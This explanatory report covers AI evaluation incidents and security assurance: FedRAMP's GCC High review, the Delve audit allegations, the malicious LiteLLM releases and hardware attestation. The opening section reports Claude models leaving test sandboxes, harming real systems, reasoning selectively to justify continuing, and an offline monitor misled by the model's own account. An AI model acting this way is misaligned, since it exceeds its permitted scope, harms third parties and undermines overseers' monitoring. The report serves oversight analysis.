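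A transcript search also depends on the transcripts being accurate. In the OpenAI case, METR found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, according to noze. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence in its four incidents. Network logs would have been a useful second source because they record connections regardless of what the model writes.

The published figures also don't show how often isolation failed. The July review found harm in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But the statement in the prompt was false in every run with an open internet connection, even if Claude found the flag without using the connection. Anthropic has not published how many runs had an open connection.

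### From operational failure to recklessness

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model through a test. Claude was working from a false statement in its prompt, and much of its written reasoning described the internet as simulated. The newest of the three models also stopped on its own, which Anthropic cited as a reason for cautious optimism.

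By 9 September Anthropic had changed its mind and identified two faults in the models. The first was biased reasoning, meaning that Claude read the evidence selectively in ways that justified carrying on. The second was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

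Much of the new evidence concerned Mythos 5. Researchers took the results the model had received from the systems it was using and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly described such results as real in only about 1% of its actions during the incident. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the researchers asked the copies directly whether each result was real, while the original model often did not address the question. The original had also read a prompt saying that everything was simulated, which gave it a reason to be sceptical. Still, weak evidence alone cannot explain such a large gap.

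A second experiment tested whether Mythos 5's supposed belief that it was in a simulation affected its actions. The researchers returned to the point where the model was about to commit to publishing its package, edited the preceding text and repeatedly let the model continue from there. With stronger signs that the internet was real, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went beyond the test environment in about 45% of runs either way. That rate should have fallen if the belief in a simulation had been driving its actions.

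When the results included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never went ahead by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative. The model may have carried on whenever the evidence left any room for doubt, but this result makes it hard to argue that it was indifferent to real harm.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, described the company as real in its reasoning but assumed that it was part of the exercise. When researchers added a notice to the company's system that access was not permitted, the share of runs in which the model took any action against it fell from about 69% to 23%. An explicit prohibition in the instructions reduced this share to zero.

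The experiments also weaken the reassuring finding from July that the internal model stopped after recognising a real company. When researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. Anthropic notes that the model might still have stopped eventually if it had a small, independent chance of doing so at each step. But Anthropic can no longer treat the original outcome as typical of a newer model. When researchers offered the same model a way to quit without penalty soon after its target went down, it quit every time. A working exit command might therefore have prevented this incident, and perhaps the one with Opus 4.6.

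Anthropic also used tools meant to interpret a model's internal activity. These suggested that Mythos 5 may have had doubts it did not write down, but Anthropic considers the results inconclusive.

Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but this operational explanation was incomplete because it did not account for what the models did once they were online. A choice Anthropic made before release may partly explain their behaviour. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them on exercises that reward a model for accepting that it cannot finish a task. Employees found the other version much more usable, and Anthropic released that one. It now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. The safety training still in place during the hacking tests was therefore weaker than it could have been.

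### Monitors on replayed incidents

Anthropic also ran several of its monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The cyber classifiers block hacking requests in released models. Auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, checks each action before Claude carries it out. The offline monitor is an AI model that reads transcripts afterwards, mainly to look for sabotage. The table shows the share of steps each monitor blocked or flagged.

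| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
| Auto mode | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor | About 1% | About 50% | Flagged, share not published |

The classifiers end a session after one flagged step, so they would have stopped all three attacks. This supports Anthropic's statement that its released products would have blocked such behaviour. But the classifiers do not protect the tests themselves, where Anthropic does not use them because they flag so much of the intended activity. Auto mode probably did badly on the internal model's attack because it is instructed to allow ordinary capture-the-flag work, which the attack closely resembled.

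The offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It could read the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated, and it concluded that the activity was permitted. When researchers removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about half the actions. A monitor that relies on the model's account of events can fail for the same reason as the model.

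However, hiding the reasoning from the monitor does not always help. The monitor caught the internal model's incident only because the model wrote in its reasoning that it had harmed a real company. The monitor flagged nothing when it saw only the actions. Running the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, would have caught all three incidents but also produced more false alarms.

Anthropic has since built monitors that block attempts to escape from a test environment, and reports that they reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. This is expected, since the monitors were designed with these incidents in mind, and it is weaker evidence that they would catch the next incident, which may look different.

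### New conditions for testing partners

On 31 August Anthropic published a set of practices to which it had asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit. Partners should:

- run tests without internet access by default, and verify the isolation before every evaluation
- have the model itself look for ways out beforehand, offline and under close human supervision
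- confirm that the exercise has a solution
- state in the prompt which systems and actions are in scope
- monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the test, and end any run that goes out of scope

Partners should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if the isolation fails. The statement "You do not have internet access" would then be false and would give the model a reason to treat whatever it reaches as simulated.

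A model may become less likely to follow a rule given at the start of a test as the test goes on. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when researchers inserted a reminder of the scope immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when there were three steps in between. Each incident lasted more than a thousand steps, so partners may need to repeat the rule or rely on the live monitor.

Checking beforehand that an exercise could be solved would not have helped in two of the four cases either. The internal model's target worked when the test began and shut down a day later, and Opus 4.6 disabled its own target. Only monitoring during the run could have caught those changes.

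Anthropic has resumed outside testing under these practices and says it follows them too. It has not described how it checks that partners comply. This matters because the original failure also involved an arrangement between two companies that neither had verified.

METR may be able to supply the missing information. By 9 September it had agreed to investigate the four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to a wide range of transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported the following month that Anthropic was opening its internal systems to METR's researchers. This covers much of what METR has asked for in such cases, which according to The Decoder includes complete transcripts, staff interviews and the ability to run the models involved.

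METR does not appear to have published findings on the four incidents by early December 2026. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had a narrower scope. It relied solely on Anthropic's August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Almost everything known about the incidents therefore comes from Anthropic. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check part of its account.

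## Security certificates: Microsoft GCC High and LiteLLM

Few customers can put investigators inside a provider's systems, as Anthropic has agreed to do with METR. Most rely on certificates and audit reports from outside firms, which the provider usually pays to examine its controls. In December 2024 the US government approved Microsoft's GCC High cloud service, although its own reviewers had written that they lacked confidence in assessing the service's security. In March 2026 attackers released malicious versions of LiteLLM's software while the company was advertising two well-known security credentials.

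### How FedRAMP approves a cloud service

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) vets cloud services for US government agencies. The Obama administration created it to support a 2011 policy of moving agencies to the cloud. Agencies had previously vetted each service separately and sometimes interpreted the same security requirements differently. Under FedRAMP, all agencies are supposed to be able to rely on one approval. A public website, the FedRAMP Marketplace, lists approved services and those still under review.

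Many services go through three reviews. A *third-party assessment organisation*, a private firm that FedRAMP has accredited, checks the service against federal standards. The cloud provider hires and pays this firm. An agency that wants the service then does its own evaluation and can start using it if satisfied. FedRAMP's staff review the package last.

Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High) took this route. It is a version of Office 365, including email and Teams, for information whose leak could have a "severe or catastrophic" effect. In 2026, ProPublica, a US investigative news organisation, reconstructed the review from internal memos, emails, meeting minutes and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. Several of its sources are anonymous, but the most important statements come from documents, and Microsoft acknowledges that there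 was a dispute.

The Justice Department approved GCC High in early 2020 and soon deployed it. Its decision also put the product on the Marketplace as "in process", which gave Microsoft free advertising. FedRAMP received the package in April. Around that time the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes, found that agencies' reviews were sometimes poor and that FedRAMP had approved many of the resulting packages despite missing details. FedRAMP's reviewers therefore began to examine new packages more closely.

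### Diagrams of where data is encrypted

FedRAMP requires providers to encrypt data in transit, so that anyone who intercepts it cannot read it. The reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing how data moves between servers in each part of GCC High and how it is encrypted on the way. Microsoft said this was too challenging, so the reviewers suggested starting with Exchange Online, the email service.

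Months later, Microsoft sent a white paper about its encryption strategy. According to a former reviewer, it left out where data is encrypted and decrypted. A server that scans an email for viruses, for example, has to decrypt it first, so data described as encrypted in transit may be unencrypted for part of the journey. The reviewers supplied a template showing the level of detail they expected, but they say Microsoft's diagrams never reached it and the review never got past Exchange.

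John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact for the review, called the requests a "rock fetching exercise". He conceded that something was always missing from the diagrams but blamed FedRAMP for having no standard for them. Microsoft says it found other ways to share the information and provided "comprehensive documentation" throughout.

The lack of a standard could explain a few rounds of confusion, but hardly years of it, especially after the reviewers had sent a template. Members of the team told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely provided this kind of detail. Two people involved in building cloud services for federal customers said that Microsoft's engineers had struggled to map its products. People familiar with the technology attribute this difficulty to decades-old code. If these accounts are right, Microsoft may have been unable to produce the diagrams, which would be more worrying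 than a reluctance to share them.

Even a perfect diagram would have shown only how the system was configured. But a tester still needs the diagram, because nobody can check a connection between two servers without knowing that it exists.

### Two assessors' private warnings

FedRAMP recognised that assessors might hesitate to criticise the companies that paid them, so it encouraged assessors to pass on confidentially any concerns they were unwilling to raise with clients or put in official reports. A former reviewer told ProPublica that two firms Microsoft had hired, Coalfire and its successor Kratos, did this in 2020. The reviewer said both firms admitted that it was "difficult to impossible" to get enough information from Microsoft for a proper assessment.

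Kratos "absolutely refutes" that it would approve a product it could not fully vet. It stands by its recommendation of GCC High and says Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams. Kratos does not regard its conversations with FedRAMP as back-channelling. Coalfire asked for written questions and then declined to answer them. Microsoft says it always responded to assessors' requests and is not aware of any private warnings.

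The former reviewer's account of these conversations is therefore disputed, but Kratos confirms that FedRAMP put it on a corrective action plan, which can end in the loss of accreditation. According to the reviewer, FedRAMP thought Kratos should be pushing back harder against Microsoft. Kratos disagreed with FedRAMP's action but gave some of its assessors extra training.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which houses FedRAMP, says the payment arrangement creates no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet ethical and contractual expectations. It also says assessors should put problems in their formal findings so that the provider can fix them. But FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share concerns privately. A private channel is useful only if assessors sometimes leave things out of their official findings, so FedRAMP had accepted that they might. An agency that read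 only the official assessment would not have learned of any doubts an assessor had shared in private.

### Approval despite the missing evidence

In 2023, the Storm-0558 intrusion reached GCC, a cheaper version of Microsoft's government cloud that FedRAMP had already approved. After a call from the White House, FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, concluded that he had its backing to hold Microsoft to the same standards as other providers. In October he ended the review of GCC High and told Microsoft to start again if it still wanted approval.

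Conrad wrote that his staff had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 "technical deep dive" sessions, but still had no adequate diagrams. Those hours equal about 12 weeks of full-time work for one person, spread over more than three years, which is not much for such a large suite of products. According to meeting minutes, a reviewer told Justice Department officials that the team had found an issue each time it managed to look inside a "black box". The parts it had not seen therefore probably had problems too.

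Microsoft and the Justice Department opposed the decision. At a meeting in December 2023, Bergin argued that FedRAMP should essentially accept the findings of the department and the assessor. Melinda Rogers, the Justice Department official who had approved GCC High, supported him. Bergin later told ProPublica that it was not Microsoft's problem if FedRAMP would not accept the answers of auditors it had approved.

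This complaint depends on the assessor having seen enough evidence to reach a conclusion, and FedRAMP had reason to doubt that. It is still a reasonable complaint about the scheme, since an accredited assessor's work is of little use if the government has to repeat it.

A new director, Pete Waterman, restarted the review in 2024 with a different team, which set aside the argument over diagrams and tried to examine Microsoft's evidence directly. The team got through only two of the many services, Exchange Online and Teams, and found fundamental issues, including with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how promptly it fixed them. In its summary, the team reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture." Microsoft says FedRAMP never gave it this feedback. When ProPublica read the findings to Bergin, he called them "pretty damning" and said such language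 would normally accompany a rejection.

FedRAMP approved GCC High on 26 December 2024. According to the team's summary, a refusal "would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H", so an approval with conditions was the "better value". By then, GCC High had spread to other agencies and to defence contractors such as Boeing. Agencies could use the product during the review, so a refusal became more disruptive with each year the review continued.

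A cover report described the deficiencies, warned of unknown risks, and urged agencies to read the package carefully and take any questions to Microsoft. Microsoft says it has since met the conditions of the approval. An agency that saw only the word "authorized" on the Marketplace would not have known that the reviewers could not determine whether all data in GCC High was encrypted in transit.

### A smaller FedRAMP

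FedRAMP now has about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. Its director has said the staff are "entirely focused on" issuing approvals at a record pace. People who have worked for the programme told ProPublica that it has become little more than a rubber stamp. The GSA replied that since GCC High's application arrived in 2020, FedRAMP has undergone "significant reforms to strengthen governance" and now operates with stronger oversight.

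In 2024 the White House wanted FedRAMP to validate providers' security claims, including those about complex architectures and encryption. The GSA now describes a narrower role, which is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to ensure that agencies have enough information to decide for themselves. On this view, GCC High's cover report was adequate because it disclosed what the reviewers did not know. But agencies often lack the staff for a thorough review, and most would struggle to get answers that FedRAMP could not get in four years.

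The same division of work affects AI, because the administration is encouraging agencies to adopt cloud-based AI tools that draw on large amounts of sensitive information. FedRAMP, as the GSA describes it, no longer judges whether such a tool is secure, so an agency would be mistaken to treat FedRAMP approval as that judgement.

### Engineers in China

Microsoft's government clouds also depended on a support arrangement unknown to some of the officials responsible for the data. In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for a decade used foreign engineers, including some in China, to maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems under the supervision of US-based "digital escorts". The escorts often had much less technical skill than the engineers, so they might not have recognised a harmful change.

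Pentagon rules barred foreigners from accessing the department's most sensitive data. Microsoft developed the escort arrangement to satisfy Defense Department officials who were concerned about its foreign employees, which suggests that some officials knew such employees were involved. But ProPublica later reported that Microsoft had not told the department it used engineers in China. Microsoft defended the programme as "tightly monitored" but stopped using China-based engineers for the department's systems within days of the report.

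Microsoft then confirmed that it had used a similar arrangement in GCC, whose customers included parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments. It said it had disclosed the details in documents submitted to FedRAMP, but it cited security in refusing to release them and would not say whether they mentioned China. Microsoft could count a general reference to supervised support staff as disclosure, but that might not alert a reader to the link to China, which worried security experts most because Chinese law gives officials broad powers to collect data.

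Microsoft acknowledges that the written security plan for GCC High it gave the Justice Department did not mention foreign engineers. The department's rules allowed only US citizens to help maintain its systems unless it granted a waiver. Microsoft says it told Justice officials about the engineers before 2020, but a department employee told ProPublica that officials learned of them from the news organization's reporting.

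Even if Microsoft did tell some officials about the arrangement before 2020, anyone who later relied on the written plan would not have found this exception there, and testing encryption or filters would not have uncovered it. Amazon and Oracle told ProPublica that they used no staff in China to support federal customers, and Google said its support staff met the government's location and citizenship requirements. Checking those claims would require staffing and access records.

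### SOC 2 and ISO 27001

Businesses that want assurance about a supplier often ask for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. A certified public accountant (CPA) examines the supplier's controls under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and gives an opinion on them. AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki explains in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that the report can cover any combination of security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Two companies with "SOC 2" on their websites may therefore have had very different examinations.

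According to Schellman, an audit firm, a Type I report covers only the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls operated effectively, usually over six to twelve months (Wolters Kluwer, 2022).

The insurer's label check that failed every Sunday night could pass a Type I examination. The result of a Type II examination would depend on which nights the auditor checked. An auditor who chose five nights at random from six months would miss every Sunday about 46% of the time, compared with about 2% for 25 nights.

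ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and a company becomes certified after an independent audit confirms that it conforms. SOC 2 is not a certification, as Pawlicki stresses, but companies often present it as one. LiteLLM, for example, described itself on its website as "SOC-2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certified", according to TechInformed.

### The malicious LiteLLM releases

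LiteLLM makes an AI gateway, software that sits between an application and the models it uses. Developers can use it to send requests to more than 100 models and track their spending. A gateway therefore often runs where the keys to several AI services are stored.

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the Python package repository. They collected passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets from the computers that installed them and sent these to a server outside LiteLLM's control. The versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. A bug in the malware caused a crash that led to its discovery.

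The potential reach was large. TechInformed reports that a week later, the package was downloaded almost 3.5 million times in one day. That rate equals about 97,000 downloads in 40 minutes, although many of them could have been of older, harmless versions. LiteLLM said its own cloud service and its official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, were unaffected.

LiteLLM traced the breach to Trivy, a security scanner that it ran automatically when preparing new releases. Attackers had taken over Trivy's releases on 19 March. LiteLLM's release process did not restrict Trivy to a known version, and it kept long-lived publishing credentials where the compromised scanner could reach them.

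A valid SOC 2 report or ISO 27001 certificate would not by itself have stopped the malware, because neither involves inspecting each release before customers download it. A good auditor might have noticed the long-lived credentials or the loose dependence on an outside tool, and LiteLLM might then have fixed them. The SOC 2 criteria cover supplier management, but an auditor could in good faith have found LiteLLM's supplier controls adequate, because Trivy was a legitimate tool until five days before the attack.

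The attack is not evidence that LiteLLM's certificates were false, because companies with thorough audits also suffer breaches. The doubts about the certificates came from a separate dispute that had become public a few days before the attack.

### The allegations against Delve

TechCrunch reported that Delve, a start-up whose compliance software helps companies gather evidence for auditors, had handled LiteLLM's earlier certifications. In March 2026 an anonymous employee of one of Delve's customers accused the start-up of faking much of that evidence. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleges that the start-up supplied ready-made minutes of board meetings that never happened, wrote the auditors' conclusions for them and used audit firms that signed whatever it sent.

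DeepDelver also describes a web page that Delve generated to show outsiders the customer's security. The page was complete before the customer had done any compliance work. It listed a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in, and simulated data recoveries, neither of which had happened by the end of the process. If this account is accurate, the page claimed properties that had not been configured, let alone enforced.

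The price is another warning sign. DeepDelver writes that Delve lowered its SOC 2 offer from $15,000 to $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Spending the full $6,000 on the test would have paid $30 an hour and left nothing for the audits.

Much of the wider case rests on a leaked spreadsheet of clients' audit reports. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), an analysis found nearly identical wording in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports, including the same grammatical errors. The auditor's conclusions were identical in all 259 Type II reports, with the same word missing from one sentence.

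Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies the allegations. Delve says independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports, and that customers can choose their own auditor. It says the minutes and policies are templates, which customers are responsible for correcting, and that similar wording is normal because many companies adopt a standard set of controls.

Templates can explain why the reports describe controls in similar language, and even why they share a grammatical error, but they explain identical findings less well. Among 259 companies, some would normally have had a late access review or a missing record, and their auditors should have noted it. The pattern suggests that the auditors did not tailor their work to each client, but it does not prove that any particular control was absent. Delve says that a draft report exists before the auditors test the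 controls. This is compatible with honest work if the draft contains only background, but not if it already contains the results.

In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, conceded that the company had grown quickly and "fell short" of its own standard. Delve said it was removing some audit firms from its network, had halted automation that interacted with audits and was offering customers free re-audits. Kaushik also blamed a cyberattack by someone who had become a customer under false pretences, and said the posts mixed fabricated claims with data taken out of context.

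If the theft happened, it is more relevant to the accuser's motives than to the contents of the spreadsheet, which Kaushik acknowledges came from Delve. DeepDelver also has a stake in the dispute. According to the post, DeepDelver's company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them. Customers who did this share responsibility for what they then told their clients.

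LiteLLM announced on 30 March that it would seek both credentials again, with a different compliance vendor, Vanta, and independent auditors. The announcement did not mention Delve. Neither the general allegations nor LiteLLM's decision to repeat the work establishes whether its own reports were false.

### The accountants' response

No court, regulator or accounting body appears to have ruled on the allegations against Delve by early December 2026. According to TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve*, Y Combinator, which had invested in the company, parted ways with it, but that was a business decision. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* (2026) treats the allegations as proved and describes a class action against Mercor, a supplier to AI developers. Those claims concern weaknesses in Mercor's security, such as missing encryption, so a ruling on them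 would not necessarily decide whether Delve fabricated anything.

The AICPA has responded to the general problem without naming Delve. In February 2026, CPAs had already warned about cheap, high-volume reports in the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. Pawlicki later said some vendors had allegedly promised favourable opinions and drafted standard reports for CPAs who signed them without doing an examination. She also said most vendors hire credible firms.

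CPA firms undergo *peer review*, in which other accountants inspect a sample of their work. Under guidance from May 2026, one SOC 2 file is often not enough for this review. When reviewers see warning signs such as implausibly short timelines, they may select about five files from different partners and compare them. A firm has not met professional standards if it produces identical reports, risk assessments and tests because it did not respond to each client's risks, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026).

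A copied report can look good on its own, so the right test is to compare it with other reports. A customer who receives only one supplier's report can't do this. Peer review is also limited, because some of the people who sign these reports may not be licensed or enrolled in it. Pawlicki notes that signing fraudulent reports in those circumstances violates state law.

### When the assessed company pays

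Kratos and Coalfire depended on Microsoft for only one client's fee. An auditor that gets most of its work through a single compliance platform has more to lose, because it could lose every client the platform sends if it becomes known for finding problems. DeepDelver claims that more than 99% of Delve's clients had gone through one of two audit firms in the preceding six months. Development Corporate reports that one of the two, Accorp, has denied any affiliation with Delve. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) warns auditors to examine any contract that makes them financially dependent on a tool provider or gives it control over their evidence or judgement.

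Changing who pays for evaluations would not remove every conflict of interest. Microsoft did not pay the Justice Department to evaluate GCC High, but once the department had deployed the product, Rogers and her colleagues had their own reasons to want FedRAMP to approve it. Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025 and says there was "absolutely no connection" between the hire and her decisions on GCC High. An agency that has already moved its email to a service is a poor judge of whether to refuse it, regardless of where its officials later work.

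FedRAMP's own reviewers had no such fee at stake, and they put their doubts in writing. The evidence about GCC High was incomplete, so a careful agency could at least find out what was missing and ask Microsoft for it. Delve's customers had files that looked complete, but it is disputed whether the documents describe anything that happened, so asking for more documents would not help them. IANS advises companies to pick five to ten of their advertised controls at random and verify that current evidence exists for each. For a backup, that could mean restoring a file, which is harder to fake than meeting minutes.

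## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and hardware proof of what is running

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. It lets the phone check a server's software just before sending any data, whereas a certificate records an auditor's past conclusions about a supplier.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains why the company wanted a way to verify what its servers are running. An AI server has to read a request to answer it, so the provider cannot use the end-to-end encryption that protects messages between two phones. Researchers generally have no way to verify a provider's promise not to log requests. A new version of the software might start logging them, or an engineer dealing with an outage might record thousands by accident.

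### From the server's chip to the phone

Most services of this kind use a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including its administrators. The hardware can also produce an *attestation*, a signed statement that identifies the software it has loaded. On Apple's own chips, PCC treats the whole server as the protected area. The check works as follows:

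1. Apple inspects each server's parts, seals the case and arms a switch that detects tampering. After more checks in the data centre, it issues a certificate for keys held in the server's security chip.
2. When the server starts, its hardware loads only code that Apple has signed and takes a *measurement* of it. This is a hash, a short string calculated from the software, and changing a single line of code would change the hash.
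3. The hardware signs a statement linking the measurement to the server's encryption key.
4. Apple publishes the measurement of every release in a *transparency log*, a public list to which it can add entries but from which it cannot remove any without detection.
5. The phone checks the certificate and compares the signed measurement with the log. If they match, it encrypts the request so that only servers it has checked can read it. Otherwise it sends them nothing.

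Apple could write a secret version of the software that copied users' requests, but phones would not send requests to it unless Apple listed it in the public log.

Phones can start using a logged release before anyone has examined it. Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if the relevant updates come out. A release that didn't match Apple's claims could therefore run for weeks before outsiders could inspect it, although it would leave permanent evidence.

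Apple also removed some of the usual ways for data to leak. The servers have no remote command line for administrators and no general-purpose logging. A relay run by an outside company hides the user's IP address, so an attacker who controlled one server could not easily direct a particular person's requests to it.

The phone cannot verify the first step, Apple's inspection of the hardware. An independent observer monitors the inspection. Apple has also published a conventional audit report, *SOC 3* (2026), which covers its controls from May 2025 to April 2026 over the system that provisions PCC.

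### What a matching measurement leaves open

A measurement identifies the software but is not evidence of its quality. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out that attestation cannot rule out vulnerabilities or backdoors. PCC has had a serious fault that, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), might have let an attacker in a privileged position on the network obtain sensitive information from the server software. Apple fixed the fault in a later release, but the faulty releases would have passed the phone's check because Apple had listed them. According to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), an outsider used Apple's public research tools to find the fault and received $150,000.

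Attestation also can't show that the provider's policy is adequate. If Apple published software that kept every request for a year, the attestation would be just as valid.

A server's behaviour may depend partly on settings that the measurement does not include. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents, reproduces the contents of Apple's updated security guide. These contents include settings that Apple can change while a server is running, and servers that check other servers for the phone. A reviewer would need to find out which settings can affect privacy and whether the attestation covers them.

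The same contents include an agent with "bounded cross-request state", meaning it carries some information from one request to the next. In 2024 Apple promised to retain no user data after returning a response. The two descriptions are compatible if the agent deletes everything when the conversation ends, but a reader of the original promise would expect the data to be deleted after each response.

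### PCC in Google's data centres

On 8 June 2026 Apple announced that it was extending PCC to Google Cloud for its most demanding AI features. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes servers with Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs), Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple still controls the PCC software, and its devices trust only software it has approved, but these servers are in Google's buildings.

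For this arrangement, Apple added an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service. It also made the attestation of components that could leak users' data depend on at least two independent vendors, so one vendor's faulty or malicious security chip should not be enough to make a phone accept a false attestation.

Apple wrote that its core requirements "remain exactly the same", but also that the service would gain its full set of protections gradually over a summer preview. Apple did not list which protections would arrive late.

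### Google's Private AI Compute

In November 2025, Google introduced a similar service, Private AI Compute, to run its Gemini models on sensitive data from people's devices. Like PCC, it hides users' IP addresses and is designed to keep administrators from accessing users' data. The two services differ mainly in who checks the attestation.

A phone using Private AI Compute encrypts its request with a key it already has. Google's internal key store decrypts the request only for a server that has a token from Borg Prime, the system that assigns work to Google's computers. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's attestation. The phone therefore relies on Google to check the attestation.

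Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) states that the company publishes hashes of its server programs before they handle traffic. But at launch, the attestation check used "internal reference values", and Google was still only planning to let outside experts inspect the evidence from phones and servers.

Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the design. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) describe the review in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*. It took 100 person-days and did not cover the phone apps or the underlying AMD-based TEE platform. They concluded that Google had robustly limited the risk to users' data "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so", meaning to expose it. A rogue administrator should not be able to get the data, but Google could authorise a modified server that copied it.

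Anderson and colleagues consider this unavoidable because the chipmaker can always build in a way to extract data. Computing on encrypted data would avoid the problem, but it is far too slow for AI models.

Their argument also applies to Apple, because it designs the original PCC chips and writes the phone's software. But a change to the server software would be harder for Apple to hide, because phones would reject any version missing from the public log. Google's internal systems, under its 2025 design, could have approved an altered server without giving outsiders evidence they could check.

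Google's 2025 brief called Private AI Compute "ephemeral by design" and said attackers could not access past data. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) now introduces a persistent memory that protects users' data across devices. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, describes it as planned. NCC Group reviewed the 2025 system, so its review does not show whether the new memory is well protected.

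### Tying a safety test to a model

Hardware can also attest that a particular test was run on a particular model. AI developers don't want to give auditors their models, and auditors don't want developers to see the test questions, because developers could use them to train a model to pass. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the test in a trusted execution environment (TEE) that neither party can look inside.

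The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and questions. The developer and the auditor check the attestation of the trusted execution environment (TEE), then send the encrypted model and test to the TEE. The TEE runs the test and releases one overall score. It also signs a statement linking that score to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and publishes it in a transparency log.

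After the audit, users send their prompts to a TEE that loads the model only if its hash matches that of the audited model. Each answer comes with an attestation that links it to the prompt, the model and the audit score. A user who receives a harmful answer could give the attestation to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

The researchers built a prototype on AWS's Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE, that ran the smallest Llama 3.1 model, which has eight billion parameters. They compressed the model to fit and gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests, which covered general knowledge, summarization and toxic conversations. For comparison, they ran the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU.

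| Measure | Compressed model in a TEE | Uncompressed model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, in tokens (pieces of text) per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on the knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic outputs | 2.4% | 2.6% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the TEE and eight minutes on the GPU. According to the table, the TEE run costs about 48 times as much as the GPU run. The paper's summary gives a factor of 21.7, but that matches the cost of running the model on an ordinary processor without a TEE. Most of the extra cost came from not using a GPU, and adding the TEE then roughly doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with TEE support could reduce the total overhead to about five times.

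The design lets the TEE optionally compress a model and certify that the smaller version came from the larger one. The developer can then have the smaller version audited and offer users the full one. However, the two versions' knowledge scores differ, so they may also behave differently on a safety test.

Everyone involved also has to trust the maker of the TEE, in this case AWS. The researchers suggest repeating an audit on several makers' hardware so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. But this gives attackers more targets, since breaking any one TEE could expose the model or the test questions.

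The auditors in the Delve case allegedly signed identical conclusions for hundreds of companies. With attestable audits, they would have had to run something on each client's model to produce a valid result. They could still have written a test that every model passes, so the regulator needs to review the code.

### Proof that a filter checked an answer

An audit score describes a model's results on a test, but later requests may still bypass a filter. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes how to attach proof that a filter ran to individual answers, in case a developer advertises a well-known open-source filter but skips or alters it.

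The developer puts the filter and its settings into a small public program that runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE). The hardware measures this program before the developer's private AI agent is loaded, and everything the agent receives or sends passes through the program. For each answer, the TEE signs the program's measurement together with a hash of the prompt and the answer. A user can compare the measurement and hash with the published program and the text they received, without learning how the agent works.

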